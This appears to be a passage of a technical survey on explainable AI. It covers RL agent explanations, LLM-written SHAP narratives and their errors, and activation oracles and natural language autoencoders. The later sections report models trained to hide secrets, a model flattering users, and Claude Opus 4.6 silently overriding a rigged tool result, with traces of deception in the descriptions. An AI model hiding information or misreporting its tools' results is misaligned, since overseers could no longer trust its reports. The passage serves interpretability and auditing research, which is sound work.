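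Raters also preferred the templated facts to phrases that another attention mechanism picked out of the game's text. They found the phrases relatively more human-like, as might be expected, since people wrote them. But all these evaluations of the explanations rely on people's opinions. A more direct test would be to delete a highly weighted fact, including from q, and see whether the agent types something else.

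### Splitting an agent's value into its sources

Many agents choose the action with the highest action-value, Q(s, a), a single number that doesn't show where the expected reward would come from. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that takes the long way round a wall. Knowing that the long way has the higher value is of little use to a user. It would be more useful to know that the short way passes a flight of stairs, and that the agent lost reward in training for falling down them.

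To recover this information, the researchers train extra networks alongside the agent, one for each source of reward. They call these networks influence predictors. In the basic version, the predictor for source c learns to satisfy

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

Here r^c is the reward from that source alone, such as the penalty for falling down the stairs, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the reward, U_c measures how strongly a source affects a situation, whether the reward is positive or negative.

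When a user asks why the agent didn't go up, the software simulates the agent's route and the user's alternative, averages each predictor along both, and fills in a template for the sources whose averages differ. The answer might include "I fear falling down the stairs". The word "fear" comes from the template and reflects only a higher average for the stairs on one route than on the other.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked whether the predictors matched the agent. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, they added up the predictors for good sources, subtracted those for bad ones and compared the result with the agent's own value for each state. Over nine test runs the error averaged 3.13%. For an agent with a fixed policy, a close match is what one would expect if every predictor has learned its source correctly, because the total reward the agent can expect is the sum of what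 it can expect from each source:

$$V(s) = \sum_c V_c(s)$$

This is good evidence that the predictors together account for the agent's values, at least for one trained agent on one map, but weaker evidence that any particular sentence in an explanation is right. If the predictor for wood is too high and the one for stone is too low, the errors can cancel in the total, and an explanation that singles out wood will still be wrong. A small error in the values can also be large compared with the difference between two options. In an example from the researchers' other test environment, the averages for the two routes were 9.84 and 9.66, less than 2% apart.

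The other environment, MiniGrid, is a simple grid with a goal and some dangerous objects. There the researchers compared actions instead of values. The predictors favoured the agent's action 72% of the time, or 76% when a trained classifier combined them. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one predictor was above 0.1, and passed 90% at higher thresholds, so the explanations are probably most reliable near things that matter.

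A likely reason is that the researchers set γ to 0.5 for the MiniGrid predictors and 0.99 for the agent. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight for the agent, but only 0.1% for the predictors. An explanation could therefore leave out a distant goal that the agent's choice depended on.

The sentences did help people predict the agent. In a study with 81 participants, the researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed the agent's route wrongly. They then gave three groups different kinds of explanation and a fourth group none, and asked everyone for two more predictions. Of those who read experiential explanations, 86% got both right, compared with 67% of those who saw the values of the two routes, 63% of those who saw a heat map and 55% of those who got no explanation. With about 20 people in each group, only the difference between experiential explanations and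 no explanation was statistically significant. The experiential text also named the dangerous object, which the other groups had to work out.

### A causal graph drawn by hand

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) answers "why?" and "why not?" questions with a graph of causes and effects in the agent's world. A designer draws the graph by hand and labels each arrow between two variables with the action that connects them. While the agent trains, the software uses the agent's experience to fit an equation for each arrow, which estimates how much the action changes the variable the arrow points to.

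Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building a base and fighting an opponent. The graph has nine variables and four actions. One chain starts with building supply depots and ends with destroyed units and buildings, which bring the reward. If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot, the software gives this chain. It would shorten a longer chain to its first and last links. If the user asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the software uses the equations to find a situation where barracks would have been the better choice. In the researchers' example, that situation has three supply depots and the agent had one, so the answer is that the agent needed more depots to reach its goal of destroying more units and buildings.

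The equations have to fit what happened in the game, but the arrows are the designer's assumptions. Even if both are right, they describe how the game responds to actions. Inferring the agent's reasons requires a further assumption, that the agent chooses whatever will bring it closer to the reward. Madumal and colleagues make this assumption when they use the equations to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time for the StarCraft agent. In five other environments, the best results ranged from 57% to 86%. The lowest was for a walking robot whose continuous movements the method can't handle properly.

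Good predictions make the explanations more credible but don't prove them. An agent that had learned a fixed building order, like the maze agent with its fixed opening, might be just as predictable even if destroying things was not its reason for building depots.

A study with 120 people tested whether the explanations helped them predict the agent's actions. Participants watched clips of the game, asked questions about the agent's actions and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. They got two points for a right answer and one for "I don't know". The average score was 10.9 out of 16 with the causal explanations, 9.0 with simpler explanations that named relevant variables, and 8.5 with none. The improvement is statistically significant but modest, since answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. Trust did not increase significantly. Participants also saw the relevant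 part of the graph as a picture, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Explanations from behaviour alone

Methods that use only an agent's behaviour can be applied to any agent. Zhang and colleagues fit a decision tree to an agent's choices and give the relevant branch to a language model. They tested this method on agents with hand-written strategies, so they could check the explanations against what each agent was trying to do, which is rarely known in this field.

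Some of the test cases were moves that fit two strategies, like the engineer's step east in the search-and-rescue game. When the agent was exploring and ignoring the rubble, explanations written from a branch of the tree identified its strategy in 90% of 20 cases. Explanations written from a sample of the agent's states and moves, or from the current situation alone, never did. Without the tree, the language model described the agent as trying to clear rubble as soon as possible, presumably because that is the obvious thing to do in a rescue. Even with the tree, the explanations often got the details wrong. When exploring agents were heading for something further off, the explanations named the right strategy in 90% of cases but the right goal in only 25%.

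Training pushes the tree to make the same choices as the agent, including in situations that the tree's own choices lead to. The prompt then asks the language model to reason from the branch, although the model can still add things that aren't in it. It is still an assumption that the agent decides by anything like the tree's rules. That assumption is reasonable for agents whose strategies people wrote as rules, but a neural network might make the same choices for other reasons, just as the two banks' models agreed about every loan applicant for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations aren't guaranteed to show the agent's real decision process, and argue that they need only be faithful enough to be useful.

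Twenty-nine participants predicted the agent's next move more accurately with the tree-based explanations than with none, and about as accurately as with explanations by a human expert. They also predicted better than with the explanations written from sampled moves, but showed no significant preference between the two, so asking them which was more helpful would have missed almost all of the difference. In interviews, some participants said that an explanation didn't fit what the agent was doing, but that they liked it anyway because it could be true of some other agent.

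*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to summarise an agent's whole policy instead of explaining single moves. Hand-written rules turn 50 episodes of play into text, recording what was in the agent's view, what it did and how much reward it had collected. GPT-4 Turbo writes ten summaries of this record, and the software picks one that is neither the most generic nor the most unusual. The rules keep the record close to what happened and limited to what the agent could see, but nothing similar constrains how GPT-4 Turbo summarises it. Choosing among ten summaries won't remove a mistake that most of them share.

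The researchers had six graduate students in reinforcement learning watch two-minute videos of the agents and write their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered about 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted about 82% of the points in the model's summaries, with half marks for partial matches. All the relevant students rejected the point that an agent "frequently checks for walls". These scores measure whether a summary correctly describes what an agent does. Since the students also saw only behaviour, they couldn't confirm what the agent relied on.

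A reader can easily miss that difference. One agent could see only the 3 × 3 squares around it, and its summary described it as using a method of following the wall on its right. One person in a later user study was puzzled that an agent turned unexpected corners, and wrote that the summary "explains why". But a phrase like "right-wall method" names the pattern of turns. The agent might have learned that pattern because it is a good way to search a room, or because it happened to work in the rooms where it trained.

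That user study had 192 participants, and 75.5% thought the text was better than a video of selected highlights for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. Admoni and colleagues then gave each participant either texts or highlight videos, and asked them to pick, from three short clips, the agent that each text or video described. The two groups did about equally well on all three agents. For the short-sighted agent, text readers were significantly more confident in their answers but not significantly more accurate.

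## Narratives written from feature scores

Many of the models that people want explained make a single prediction from a table of facts, such as a bank's model that scores loan applicants. To explain a prediction, researchers usually calculate a score for each input, most often with a method called SHAP. Few applicants could interpret a SHAP value of 0.35, so a language model turns the scores into a few sentences, called a narrative. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises work by Martens and colleagues, who found that general users thought the narrative more convincing than the SHAP scores alone in 93% of cases.

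### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, measures how far each input moved a prediction away from the model's average output. It starts from that average, adds the applicant's facts one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The change can depend on which facts are already in, so SHAP averages it over every possible order:

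$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\big]$$

Here n is the number of inputs, S is the set of inputs that come before input i in a given order, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the inputs in S.

The bank's loan model adds 0.1 to an applicant's risk for a low income, 0.7 for a listed postcode and 0.2 for a late payment. Suppose each applies to half of all applicants, independently of the others, so the average risk is 0.5. For an applicant with all three, adding the postcode replaces its average contribution of 0.35 with 0.7, so the expected risk rises by 0.35. The order in which the features are added makes no difference here, because the model sums their contributions.

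| Input | Applicant's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 1 | +0.35 |
| Late payment | 1 | +0.10 |
| Low income | 1 | +0.05 |

The SHAP values sum to 0.5, the gap between the average risk of 0.5 and this applicant's risk of 1.0. An applicant living outside the listed areas would have a postcode value of −0.35.

### A narrative with four errors

Given this table, a language model might write:

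> The model put this applicant's risk at 1.0, so the bank refused the loan. The main cause was a record of three late payments, which raised the risk sharply. The postcode came second and also raised the risk, because people in that area tend to have insecure jobs. The applicant's low income reduced the risk slightly.

It reads well, but it contains four errors:

| Error | In the narrative | In the SHAP table |
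|---|---|---|
| Rank | Late payments matter most, then the postcode | The postcode has 0.35 and the late payment 0.10 |
| Value | Three late payments | A value of 1, meaning only that "late payment" applies |
| Sign | Low income reduced the risk | Low income raised it by 0.05 |
| Invented cause | People in the area have insecure jobs | Nothing about jobs |

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) includes a narrative about a student's exam prospects with errors of value, sign and rank. The narrative gives the student's value for going out as 5 instead of 4, presents weekend drinking as helpful although its SHAP value was negative, and swaps the importance ranks of going out and past failures.

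### Scoring a narrative against its table

Explingo, the MIT system that rewords SHAP scores, is built from two language models (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024). The first, the Narrator, receives each feature's name, value and SHAP score, and sample narratives that show the style to use. The second, the Grader, marks the result for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness, so the marks depend on a language model's judgement. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, the narratives' marks were particularly good for accuracy and completeness, though some narratives were less concise.

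Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) use a more mechanical check in *How good is my story?*. They give a language model the four features with the largest SHAP values and ask for a narrative of about ten sentences. A second language model lists the rank, sign and any number the narrative gives for each feature, and ordinary code compares this list with the SHAP table. For each kind of information, the score is the share of listed entries that match.

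The loan narrative would have a rank accuracy of 1/3, because swapping two features puts both in the wrong place. Its sign accuracy would be 2/3. Its value accuracy would be 0 if only stated numbers counted, because the one number it gives for a feature is wrong, but He and Martens count a missing number as correct, which would raise the score to 2/3. The invented cause doesn't lower any of these scores.

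### Revising narratives with critics

He and Martens used the same kind of check to correct narratives automatically. They began with 100 narratives about a model's predictions, 20 from each of five datasets on subjects such as credit, exams and strokes. To leave room for improvement, they chose the worst of four batches, in which about 30 narratives had at least one error. A language model then revised them up to twice, with different kinds of feedback. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did all the work, the results were:

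| Design | Feedback on each narrative | Narratives with errors at the end | Rank accuracy (0.905 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Which feature is wrong, and whether in rank, sign or value | 3 | 0.990 |
| Critic | Also how to correct it, summarised by a language model | 9 | 0.960 |
| Critic-Rule | Also how to correct it, written by fixed rules | 8 | 0.960 |
| Coherent | As for Critic, plus advice on making the text flow | 28 | 0.860 |
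| Coherent-Rule | As for Critic-Rule, plus advice on making the text flow | 25 | 0.878 |

The error counts overstate the Basic design's lead, because some of the remaining errors were misreadings by the language model that read the narratives. It struggled to rank features described with words like "slightly" and "minor". After checking by hand, He and Martens judged the first three designs comparable. Explicit corrections clearly helped some other models. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for example, the Basic design left 14 narratives with errors and the Critic design left 5.

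Advice on making the text flow undid most of the benefit. The critic that gave this advice was asked to judge only how well the sentences fitted together. It suggested grouping all the favourable factors, which could put the factors out of order of importance. It also sometimes suggested reversing the stated effect of a feature to fit common sense, which made the explanation more plausible but less accurate.

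A narrator can make the same mistake without any such advice. In one case, the SHAP table showed that a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage. This mistake matters because an explanation is most informative when the model has done something the reader wouldn't expect.

These mistakes may not affect everyone equally. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment. Particular feature values led the models to make plausible but false statements, and some of those values were more common in one social group than another. A more faithful narrator removed the resulting difference in accuracy between groups.

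It didn't remove all the differences. The researchers also varied whether the prompt disclosed attributes such as sex, age or race. When it did, the narrators explained less to some groups or described their cases more negatively. These groups have historically faced discrimination or are associated with worse outcomes in stereotypes. The predictive models couldn't have caused this, since they had never received the attributes. Withholding the attributes from the prompt mostly removed the effect.

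### From the text to the scores to the model

A narrative describes a table of feature scores, which in turn describes the model. The accuracy scores test only whether the narrative matches the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues note that their scores measure faithfulness to the model only if the SHAP table is itself fully faithful. He and Martens make the same assumption.

Suppose the narrator corrects all its errors and writes, "The postcode raised the risk most, followed by the late payment and then the low income." This matches the table and is true of the risk score. But the bank refuses anyone with a risk of 0.5 or more, so the postcode alone determines every decision. If SHAP were applied to the refusal itself (1 for refuse, 0 for approve), the postcode would get 0.5 and the other inputs would get 0. An applicant who read the narrative of the risk score might still work on clearing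 her late payment, even though this would not change the decision.

A SHAP table can also be misleading about the risk score. Suppose that everyone in the listed areas has a low income and nobody elsewhere does. Some versions of SHAP fill in missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. Adding "low income" then also reveals that the postcode is in a listed area, and the expected risk rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Whichever of the two inputs is added first gets the whole increase of 0.4, because adding the other afterwards changes nothing. Averaged over all orders, each gets 0.20.

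The table would be the same if the model ignored income and gave the postcode a weight of 0.8. A narrative that gave the two inputs equal importance would then have perfect rank, sign and value accuracy, even though the model ignored income.

Some evidence suggests that SHAP values can be only weakly related to how a model behaves. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The features had been identified with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler parts. The size of the SHAP values correlated only modestly with the size of the effects, at about 0.26 in one set of tests and 0.28 in another, and there was no significant relationship for direction. In that setting, a narrative could report every sign in the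 table correctly and still not help readers tell which way a feature pushed the output. However, features inside a language model are harder to score than a loan applicant's income, so SHAP may do better on ordinary tables of facts.

### Reasons that the table doesn't contain

Even an accurate table doesn't show why a feature matters. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tell the narrator to briefly suggest reasons, so that it uses its general knowledge instead of only summarising the table. For example, a narrative might say that a team's fouls reduced its chance of winning an award because people dislike aggressive play. The researchers call such reasons assumptions and treat them as a matter of plausibility instead of faithfulness.

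They tried to score the assumptions by perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words) with probabilities p₀ to p_{N−1}, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{N-1} p_i\Big)^{-1/N}$$

"Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". But He and Martens note that perplexity proved ineffective for assumptions in full narratives, and their own trial of it was also uninformative. Even a better version of the measure would only show that a reason is conventional. For example, "People in that area tend to have insecure jobs" is a conventional reason and might be true, but the loan model contains nothing about jobs.

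Giving the narrator more facts doesn't solve this problem. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions of whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Its narrator receives SHAP values, medical reference material and the patient's clinical notes. The resulting explanations scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for SHAP output alone. The notes should help the narrator describe the patient correctly, but the predictive models use measurements and coded medical concepts, not the notes. A detail that appears only in the notes therefore can't have influenced the prediction, however relevant it looks to a doctor.

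### Checking that the narrative depends on the evidence

A narrator could also ignore the scores and write something plausible. Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *DISSOLVR*, tested for this with a model that predicts how well chemicals dissolve. They used the same prompt template to generate narratives for the trained model and for a copy with random settings, then had a language model rate how well each pair agreed. If the narrator relied on general knowledge of chemistry, the two narratives should have been similar. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement averaged 1.83 over 30 samples. It was lowest for the conclusions (1.37) and highest for what the narratives covered (2.53).

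Ramani and colleagues conclude that the narratives are "strictly faithful" to the evidence supplied by the model, but their result shows only that the narrator responds to that evidence. A narrator that reversed every sign would also write very different narratives for the two models, and so would one that accurately reported misleading SHAP values. The narratives' conclusions were also bound to differ somewhat, because the prompts include each model's prediction. Comparing two narratives for the same trained model would have shown how much they vary even when the model doesn't change.

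The researchers also asked 22 chemists to judge explanations of 15 predictions. The chemists rated the explanations' quality 3.75 out of 5 on average, and their trust in the predictions rose from 3.58 to 3.75. But when they sorted the solubilities into five ranges on their own, they were right 17.9% of the time, less than the 20% expected from guessing. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the explanations were right about the chemistry, and no evidence about what the model relied on.

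### Testing each claim on the model

The surest way to find out whether a claim is true of a model is to test it on the model. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system called FAX that does this before the user sees the explanation:

1. A language model chooses explanation tools, such as SHAP, and writes a draft from their output.
2. It splits the draft into separate claims and notes the evidence for each.
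3. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests, such as changing an input and running the model again.
4. It removes or rewrites claims that fail, and leaves out or qualifies those that it couldn't settle.

For the loan model, FAX would reject the claim that a low income caused the refusal, because the bank still refuses when that input is 0. It would keep the claim about the postcode. But like an erasure test, FAX can reject a good explanation when the other inputs are enough to produce the same decision.

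To evaluate FAX, the researchers trained three agents to play the survival game Crafter. One got extra rewards for progress towards diamonds, another got extra rewards for collecting items, and the third got a penalty for attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game wasn't enough to explain what a particular agent would do. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of how the agent would act if some detail of the game were different. The researchers then made each change and ran the agent. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 41 scenarios.

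| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model without explanation tools | 0.14 |
| Output of the tools, shown directly | 0.20 |
| Language model free to use the tools as it likes | 0.18 |
| FAX's planning and drafting, without any checks | 0.17 |
| The same, with general reflection on the draft but no tests | 0.18 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

Language models wrote fluent explanations even without testing any claims, scoring 0.96 or more out of 1 for fluency. Asking the model to reflect on its draft did not make the explanation more faithful. In a separate comparison using identical drafts, FAX scored 0.40, while the reflected and unrevised versions both scored 0.18. FAX did better than reflection alone in 34 of the 41 scenarios. This is strong evidence that testing the claims, rather than rewriting alone, improved faithfulness.

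More than half the predictions drawn from FAX's explanations were still wrong. The language model that wrote the predictions may have caused some of these errors. With a smaller model, FAX scored only 0.28, though that was still the highest score. The benchmark may also favour FAX, because its explanations can report the results of changes very similar to those used for scoring. In a second set of experiments, on tables of facts, the researchers gave less weight to predictions that only repeated such a result, but they don't describe doing this for Crafter. They also didn't test whether the explanations helped people predict the agents' behaviour.

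Those experiments covered diabetes, credit and reoffending, and tested whether an explanation predicted which way a change would move the model's output. FAX scored 0.70, where guessing would score about 0.5. A language model with no access to the predictive model scored 0.74, probably because it had already learned what usually goes with diabetes or bad credit. On familiar data like this, an explanation can score well by describing how such things are usually related, without describing what the predictive model does.

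## Descriptions written by reading activations

An explanation written from feature scores can mention only the model's inputs. The model's activations can also contain information it has inferred, such as a guess about who is asking a question or an answer it hasn't given yet. Researchers have trained two kinds of language model to put this information into words. An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a general description of one. Both read the activations of a target model, which is also a language model.

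### Asking a question about an activation

A language model turns each token of its prompt into a list of numbers, which its layers then transform step by step. An activation is also a list of numbers, so software can insert one from the target model partway through this process. The prompts in *Activation Oracles* give the number of the layer that the activations came from, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software changes the numbers at each placeholder:

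$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here h_i is the oracle's list at placeholder i, v_i is the activation from the target model, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. Dividing v_i by its length and multiplying it by the length of h_i gives it the same length as h_i, so activations from any layer reach the oracle at the same strength.

An oracle starts as a copy of the target model and has to learn what the inserted numbers mean. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know from the text the target model was processing when they recorded the activation. Some questions are about instructions in that text, such as to talk like a pirate. Others have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a film review is positive. In about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before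 or after the activations, which needs no labelling.

None of these questions is about what the target model relied on, because nobody has a set of correct answers to that. Researchers hope an oracle will learn a more general skill and report information that is in the activation but not in the text.

The researchers tested this on target models with secrets. Some of these models had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. With a model that followed encoded instructions in its prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%, but prompting that model in ways that made it reveal the secret worked better than either method.

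The Taboo result is good evidence that oracles can recover information that isn't in the text. The prompt didn't contain the secret word, and the oracle had learned only from the original model, before that model was taught any secret. But the oracle still failed about four times out of five, and its training hadn't taught it to express doubt, so its wrong answers looked just like its right ones.

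*Activation Oracles* also warns that an oracle may do some reasoning of its own. Suppose the target model has picked up several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. The oracle could put the clues together itself and describe a belief that the target model never had.

### Vague answers and confident inventions

Oracles have proved hard to rely on in more realistic settings. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the published oracles on a model's written reasoning about problems in maths, logic and physics. A language-model judge classed 49.4% of the answers as vague. One such answer, that the model was uncertain about its initial calculation, would fit almost any arithmetic problem. More specific answers could be badly wrong. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle's answer was that the model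 was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the answer mentioned the number of eggs laid by two hens.

Even a right answer can be hard to interpret. Oracles train mostly on predicting nearby text, so they may recover the words around an activation and answer from those, as anyone with the transcript could. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion and designed a test for it. They gave the target model complete problems and versions that lacked necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then took 54 bland phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from its reasoning about the complete problems and spliced them into its reasoning about the incomplete ones.

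The words were now identical but the model's situation was different, so an oracle that read the model's state should have answered differently. But it gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and when something was missing, it never identified what. This suggests that the oracle was responding mostly to the words, although the activations for such bland phrases may not have contained much about the missing information.

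However, oracles can sometimes detect what the text doesn't show. Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's activations very slightly towards the concept of a pirate. The model's reply looked normal, and a language model given the reply detected nothing unusual, but the oracle's answers mentioned adventure and the mysteries of the sea. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that this fits the good results on models with secrets, because training a secret into a model may shift its activations in a similar way. If so, those tests may make oracles look more useful than they would be on an ordinary model.

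The wording of the question matters too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles to read the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Simple rewordings raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10 points. For instance, in a test of why a model had held back in its answers, scores depended on whether the question was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or asked directly about ethical concerns.

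These oracles also gave confident answers that were made up. When asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one gave an unrelated theory about why people find the phrase "C4YOURSELF" memorable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such inventions harder to spot than those in a general description, because the oracle can build a story around the question. They trained the oracles to answer questions using a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

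Better training improves activation oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) replaced the questions about instructions with questions about what the target model would go on to write in its reasoning. A language model wrote these questions to be hard to answer from the text so far. This and other changes raised the oracles' score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Their answers became less vague, but the oracles still frequently invented things.

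A simple precaution is to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that recur. In a Taboo test by Bauer and colleagues, 46.6% of an oracle's answers were right. Of the answers that at least eight out of ten attempts agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced such an answer.

Bauer and colleagues also dispute one of the earlier negative results. Jakkli and colleagues had found that an oracle could barely tell when a model was changing its answer to please the user. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case where the model does this above a random case where it doesn't, was at most 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Bauer and colleagues attribute such results largely to a tendency to answer "No" to everything. In their own test, the original oracle was right only half the time, but it usually leaned more strongly towards "Yes" when "Yes" was correct,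 giving an AUC of 0.83. It isn't clear how much this tendency explains the earlier result, since that result was also an AUC, though from only 20 prompts.

### Making the description rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a model to describe activations, using no questions or known answers. Their NLA consists of two language models. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into a description a few paragraphs long, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be less accurate.

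The verbalizer begins as a copy of the target model and takes in the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. The reconstructor begins as a copy without the later layers, so it ends at the layer the activation came from. A final learned step converts the last list of numbers it computes into its reconstruction. Training aims to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

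Here h is an activation from the target model, z is a description of h that the verbalizer (AV) writes, AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h from z, and 𝔼 is the average over many activations and descriptions. The loss is zero only if every reconstruction is perfect.

The loss is hard to interpret by itself, because activations that hardly vary are easy to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

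$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the loss from ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation, h̄. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than this guess, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. For example, if guessing the average gave a loss of 0.5 and the NLA's loss was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

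Nothing in the loss stops the two models from using words as a private code. The way training starts and a later penalty keep the text readable.

Training starts with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It receives many text snippets, each cut off at a random point, and lists the four or five features that would be most important for a language model predicting what comes next. It is told to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. One snippet about Korean history breaks off partway through the title of a royal chronicle, and Claude's summary includes the passage's formal style and the need to complete the title. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This stage, called the warm start, typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

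The summaries are guesses, because Claude has seen the text but not the activation. An NLA therefore starts by imitating what a well-read observer would expect the model to be thinking, much as the Frogger system imitated what players would say. This starting point can have a lasting effect. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA warm-started on implausible statements rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

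The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that lead to good reconstructions. The reconstructor trains on the new descriptions at the same time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this reward for the verbalizer:

$$\text{reward} = -\log \lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(AV \,\Vert\, AV_{\text{init}})$$

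The first part rises as the reconstruction error falls. The second is a KL penalty, weighted by β, for departing from how the verbalizer wrote after the warm start (AV_init). This penalty keeps the text fluent. The warm start matters too, since in some early runs without it the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Even with both, the quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

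By the end of training, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by about the same amount. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers could work out what an activation should contain, though some gains were small. On one test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or nearly 600 chip-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. An activation oracle for a model more than twice that size took 90 hours on a single, somewhat better chip. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues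 consider anything longer impractical, so they have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

### Why a model answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. For one prompt that got a Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before the word "vodka", which might otherwise seem to explain the reply. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native speaker of Russian rather than English.

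Since NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for other evidence. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" wasn't necessary for the switch. They also counted how often the descriptions named each language in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In every transcript, the descriptions named the language the model would switch to well before the switch, and hardly ever named other foreign languages. This makes it unlikely that the NLA just tends to mention foreign languages, but the count is not an independent check because it relies on the NLA's own text.

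The best evidence came from the training data. The researchers suspected that some of it paired a prompt translated into English with a response mistakenly left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched. A model trained on these pairs would learn to detect small signs of the user's original language and reply in that language. The examples do not depend on the NLA's output, and they explain both the switching and the odd fixation on the user's native language. Confirming that they were the cause would require retraining the model without them.

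This case also shows an advantage of descriptions over answers. To get the same clue from an activation oracle, someone would have had to think to ask whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. A "yes" would also have been weaker evidence, because the question itself could have suggested that answer.

### Why a model ignored its tool

In another test of Opus 4.6, a user gave it an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the difference, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. From the transcript alone, the model could have been covering up the tool's result or paying no attention to it.

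The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 before using the tool, and then returned to that answer. Some also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not been planning to deceive.

They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature inside a model contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was reading the original problem. It influenced the final answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result. This is good evidence that the model calculated the answer in advance. It doesn't settle what the mentions of deception meant, and that part of the account still depends on the timing of a few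 phrases in the NLA's text.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

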